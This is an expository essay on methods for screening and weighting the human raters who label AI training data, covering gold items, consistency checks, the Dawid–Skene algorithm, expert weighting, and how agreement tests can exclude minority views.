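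Training with a pass mark puts lessons before the test. It measures whether someone can learn a developer's rules and apply them, and it suits work where the rules matter more than prior knowledge. It costs staff time to write and explain practice items, as well as the trainees' time. A trainee who learns the staff's mistakes will pass, though, and a pass says little about questions that the practice items didn't cover. Outsiders often can't check what raters learned, because researchers released their guidelines for only 34.1% of the annotation tasks in *Who Annotates in NLP?*

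### An experiment with AI interviews

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recruiters learn more about applicants from an interview than from a résumé, though the applicants were software developers rather than raters. The recruitment company micro1 advertised a junior job and randomly assigned 36,862 applicants to one of two processes. In one, recruiters chose finalists using résumés and an automated résumé score. In the other, an AI system first interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and gave them a short coding task, and recruiters chose finalists using its reports.

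Each process produced 35 finalists. Human interviewers, who didn't know which process had selected each finalist, passed 54% of those from the AI interviews and 34% of those from the résumé screen. This difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 23 points, because only 70 of the 36,862 applicants were compared. Adjusting for the finalists' recorded characteristics raises the difference to 26 points, which is just large enough to be statistically significant.

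The interviews probably added information. About 21% of the applicants who took one seemed unfamiliar with at least one of the three skills the job required. Five months later, 23% of those who had passed the AI interview had a new job, compared with 18% of those with the top résumé score. But the researchers had no data on how well anyone did the work, and two of them were affiliated with micro1, which sells the interview system. The résumé score was a weak baseline because it was a simple keyword measure.

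It isn't clear how the interviews affected applicants with advanced degrees. The paper's abstract reports that the AI system favoured applicants with fewer advanced credentials, but a later analysis found that the applicants who gained most from AI ranking were more likely to have a master's degree.

The process saved recruiters about 78 hours, but applicants spent around 3,700 hours in interviews, and about three-quarters of those invited never completed one. A rating platform that tests all applicants without paying them would also lose people who can't afford to work for free.

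### Checks during the work

Gold items are questions with known answers that a developer hides among the ordinary ones. They measure a rater's accuracy directly, but they take up raters' time, and experts must spend time establishing the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold item needs a nearly certain answer and must look like any other item. A careful rater may miss a debatable answer, and a careless rater will concentrate only on the gold items if they stand out. They suggest paying a bonus to raters who do well on the gold items. In their trials, gold items of this kind revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual survey check of telling people to choose a particular option.

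However, questions with nearly certain answers tend to be easy. Easy gold items will catch a rater who isn't reading, but they won't distinguish a pharmacist from a careful layperson. For that, a developer needs hard items whose answers other specialists have checked, and these are expensive.

Developers also need more gold items than they might expect. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a rater supplies, so someone who labels 400 items would see 20 gold ones. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, a rater whose true accuracy is 70% will pass about 24% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 80% will fail about 37% of the time. Reusing a small stock of gold items doesn't solve the problem, because workers recognise and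 flag them. To judge such a check, a reader needs the three details that *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) records: how the team chose the gold items, how often they appeared, and what score raters needed.

Repeating questions shows how consistent a rater is, even when the questions have no known correct answer. In the PRISM data, one person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

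On factual questions, inconsistency limits how accurate a rater can be. If a rater compares the same pairs of answers twice and reverses 20% of the choices, one of the two choices in each reversal must be wrong, so the rater can't be more than 90% accurate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent even when that answer is wrong.

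Continuous scoring updates a rater's record throughout the job, using gold items, repeated items or agreement with other raters. It can catch people who pass an entrance test and then stop trying, and it may show that someone else has taken over an account. One worker who passed the first test in *A Needle in a Haystack* later submitted scores faster than most people could have read the articles.

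Relying on continuous scoring alone can waste money, because the developer pays for bad work before discarding it. Zhang, Mille and colleagues compared their entrance test with a statistical filter applied afterwards to 276 unscreened workers. The filter kept 19.2% of the workers, whose alpha was 0.380, compared with 0.534 for the pretested group. Each usable rater per task cost $175 with the filter and $27 with the test. A stricter filter raised alpha to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings. Clients can rarely make such comparisons, because platforms usually build their quality controls into proprietary systems, as *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) noted.

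### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Developers can estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key. The usual method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It works because accurate raters agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, as long as raters make their mistakes independently.

In an invented example, raters A, B and C each judge whether the same 100 answers are acceptable or faulty. All three agree on 51. A is the odd one out on 11, B on 15 and C on 23. A simple version of the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which assumes that each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of answer and that both kinds are equally common, then works like this:

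1. It takes the majority's verdict on each answer as a first guess at the truth.
2. It estimates each rater's accuracy by comparing their verdicts with those guesses. A matches 89% of the time, B 85% and C 77%.
3. It uses these accuracies to calculate how likely each verdict is to be right. Where A disagrees with B and C, the majority now has only a 70% chance of being right, because A has the best record.
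4. It estimates the accuracies again, counting each verdict by its probability. On those 11 answers, B and C each get 0.70 of a point and A gets 0.30.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Rater | First estimate | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| B | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| C | 77% | 72% | 70% |

The signal from the earlier calculations, 2*p* − 1, provides a check on the final estimates. For two independent raters, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their signals. A and B agree on 74 answers, A and C on 66, and B and C on 62, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the raters are right more often than not, the only signals that fit all three products are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, which correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

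The full algorithm also estimates how common each kind of answer is and what kinds of mistake each rater makes, such as accepting faulty answers or rejecting good ones. This extra detail seems to help. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters sorting shop products and found that Dawid–Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the simulated raters was deliberately unhelpful. The simulated raters made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes, so the advantage may be smaller with real raters.

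If raters share errors, the method can badly misjudge their accuracy. Suppose A is a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time, while B and C are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer because they use the same website. The labels alone don't show whether B and C agree because they copied one source or because they both know the truth, so the algorithm will score them as perfect and the pharmacist as only 66% accurate.

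Known answers help to prevent this. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how well AI models understand video and sound, researchers fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used them to set each worker's starting accuracy. Their in-house experts had no such record, so the researchers gave them a strong starting weight, equivalent to 50 earlier observations, in effect trusting a credential until the data could replace it. Known answers are even more important with only two raters, because you can't work out how accurate each one is just from how often they agree. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labeled items as a starting point for combining the verdicts of two language models.

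### Giving better raters more weight

Once a developer has estimated its raters' accuracy, it can count their votes accordingly. For a choice between two equally likely answers, with independent raters, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

using natural logarithms. The fraction is the odds that the rater is right. The odds of independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that their vote counts for the other side.

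A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. A rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and five such raters together get 2.03. If the 90% rater prefers answer A and the other five all prefer B, the developer should choose A, although A would be right only 54% of the time. If the best rater's true accuracy were 85%, that rater's weight would be 1.73 and B would win. Twenty gold items are too few to reliably distinguish 85% accuracy from 90%.

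Simple weighting may change very little when there are few raters. In the simulation with shop products, a simple reliability-weighted vote gave the same results as a majority vote when each item had three raters, and was barely better with more. The weights also apply only to settling a single vote. The number of labels a developer should buy from each rater depends instead on the squared signal.

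Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to weight experts who estimate uncertain quantities (*Experts in Uncertainty*, 1991). Each expert first answers test questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside a good expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is badly overconfident.

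Cooke's method scores experts on calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match the true values, and on how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts with very poor calibration get no weight, so giving narrow ranges helps only those who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty.

There is fairly good evidence that these weights beat equal weights. Early comparisons often used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours weighting. In 2008, Robert Clemen tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights and found no reliable advantage. A larger analysis of this kind, published by Abigail Colson and Cooke in 2017, found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. However, Cooke had invented the method, and the studies covered professional risk assessments rather than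 chatbots' answers. A developer could adapt the idea by asking raters how confident they are in each choice and checking their confidence against gold items.

### What the inconsistency study shows

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from this data, 18.6% of the harm verdicts reversed and the average rating moved by more than 13 points.

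The details in the appendix suggest smaller effects. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew groups of five. Compared with groups drawn from all raters, groups from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 requests (11.3%), and groups from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of both sets of reversals. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' averages, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Verdicts were also unusually easy to reverse because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline requests.

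None of this shows that the more consistent raters were more accurate. They gave higher harm ratings, but there was no answer key to check those ratings against. The measure of inconsistency is also indirect, because nobody rated the same request twice. It compares how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Someone who judged each request purely by its severity could look inconsistent, because they would give low scores to mild questions about self-harm and high scores to dangerous ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing raters who look inconsistent would improve a reward model.

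The study does show that the rule for keeping raters can change the result, and that a degree requirement would be a poor substitute for selecting for consistency. Education made no detectable difference to how consistent people were, but Li and colleagues found that more educated people tended to rate requests as slightly less harmful. In these data, selecting for education would therefore make the pool slightly more lenient, whereas selecting for consistency would make it stricter.

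### Tests that also narrow the pool

Many tests compare raters' answers with those of the company's staff or the majority of other raters, as OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT partly did. On contested questions, such a test can exclude minority views at least as effectively as a degree requirement.

Suppose that 20% of applicants belong to a group that disagrees with everyone else on a quarter of the test questions, and that all applicants answer carefully. If the answer key follows the majority, everyone in the group scores 75%. A pass mark of 80% then excludes the whole group, and agreement among the remaining raters rises. By comparison, if 20% of the group and 35% of other applicants have degrees, a degree requirement would cut the group's share of the pool from 20% to 12.5%.

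*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that teams often produce high agreement in this way and then mistake it for quality. A dataset creator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. Reviewers may still demand high agreement before they accept a paper, so researchers have a reason to remove dissenters even when they want to study disagreement.

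Statistical methods can have the same effect without anyone setting a pass mark. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority group. As the two groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods got worse at recovering the minority's views but stayed accurate about the majority's. Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true label, so careful raters who hold a different view look careless.

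Their method, NUTMEG, estimates a separate answer for each group and judges raters against their own group. Its estimates of raters' carefulness correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for an older method. However, it needs enough people from each group. Five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's views with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the pool, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10%. On real ratings from POPQUORN, NUTMEG improved predictions of how each group would judge politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

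A developer can also test raters for carelessness without testing for agreement. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging raters by whether their own labels are consistent with each other, so that someone with an unusual but coherent view can stay. Coyne notes that Anthropic's early researchers banned a few people for very poor work but did not select workers by agreement, partly because they hoped varied data would make up for less checking.

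The objection is much weaker for questions of fact. A test on whether code runs, or whether two drugs interact, excludes people for being wrong, provided that someone has established the answers independently of the majority. Even on contested questions, a test has a practical advantage over a degree requirement, because the developer can see who failed which questions and change the test if it has been excluding people who hold a particular view.

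### Specialists for facts, a panel for values

A mixed design would use different tests for different parts of the job, in line with Coyne's advice to collect separate ratings on separate dimensions. Specialists would first check the facts in each answer. The developer would select these specialists using hard gold items written by other specialists, and give more weight to the judgments of those who did well. Answers with serious errors would not move on to the next stage of rating.

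A panel chosen to match the public, including in education, would then compare the remaining answers for tone and for how they handle competing values. The developer would remove panel members who weren't reading, but not those who disagreed with the majority. It would store the panel's full vote split separately from the specialists' verdicts, so it could later change how it combined them without collecting new ratings.

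Citizens' assemblies divide the work in a similar way. The 99 members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly heard from medical and legal experts before they voted on abortion in 2017. This is a precedent for the procedure, but it isn't evidence that it produces a better reward model.

The evidence for using this design to rate AI output is indirect and covers only parts of it. Wu, Hu and colleagues got somewhat better answers by training on separate ratings for different qualities, but ordinary workers supplied all the ratings. The politeness result from Ivey and colleagues suggests that keeping groups' views separate can help when the groups really differ. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of those raters' harm judgements, so at least some differences between raters were stable enough to learn. None of these experiments combined specialists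 with a representative panel and compared the resulting model with one trained on a single pool.

Cost would limit how widely a developer could use such a panel. If each rating took six minutes, two specialists at Mercor's average of $90 an hour would cost $18 per pair of answers, and 50 panel members at $16 an hour would cost $80. Having both groups rate 33,000 pairs would cost about $3.2 million. If the specialists rated every pair but the panel rated only the 1,000 most contested, the total would fall to about $670,000. The developer would then have to decide which questions counted as contested, and a small group of similar raters could easily miss some of them.
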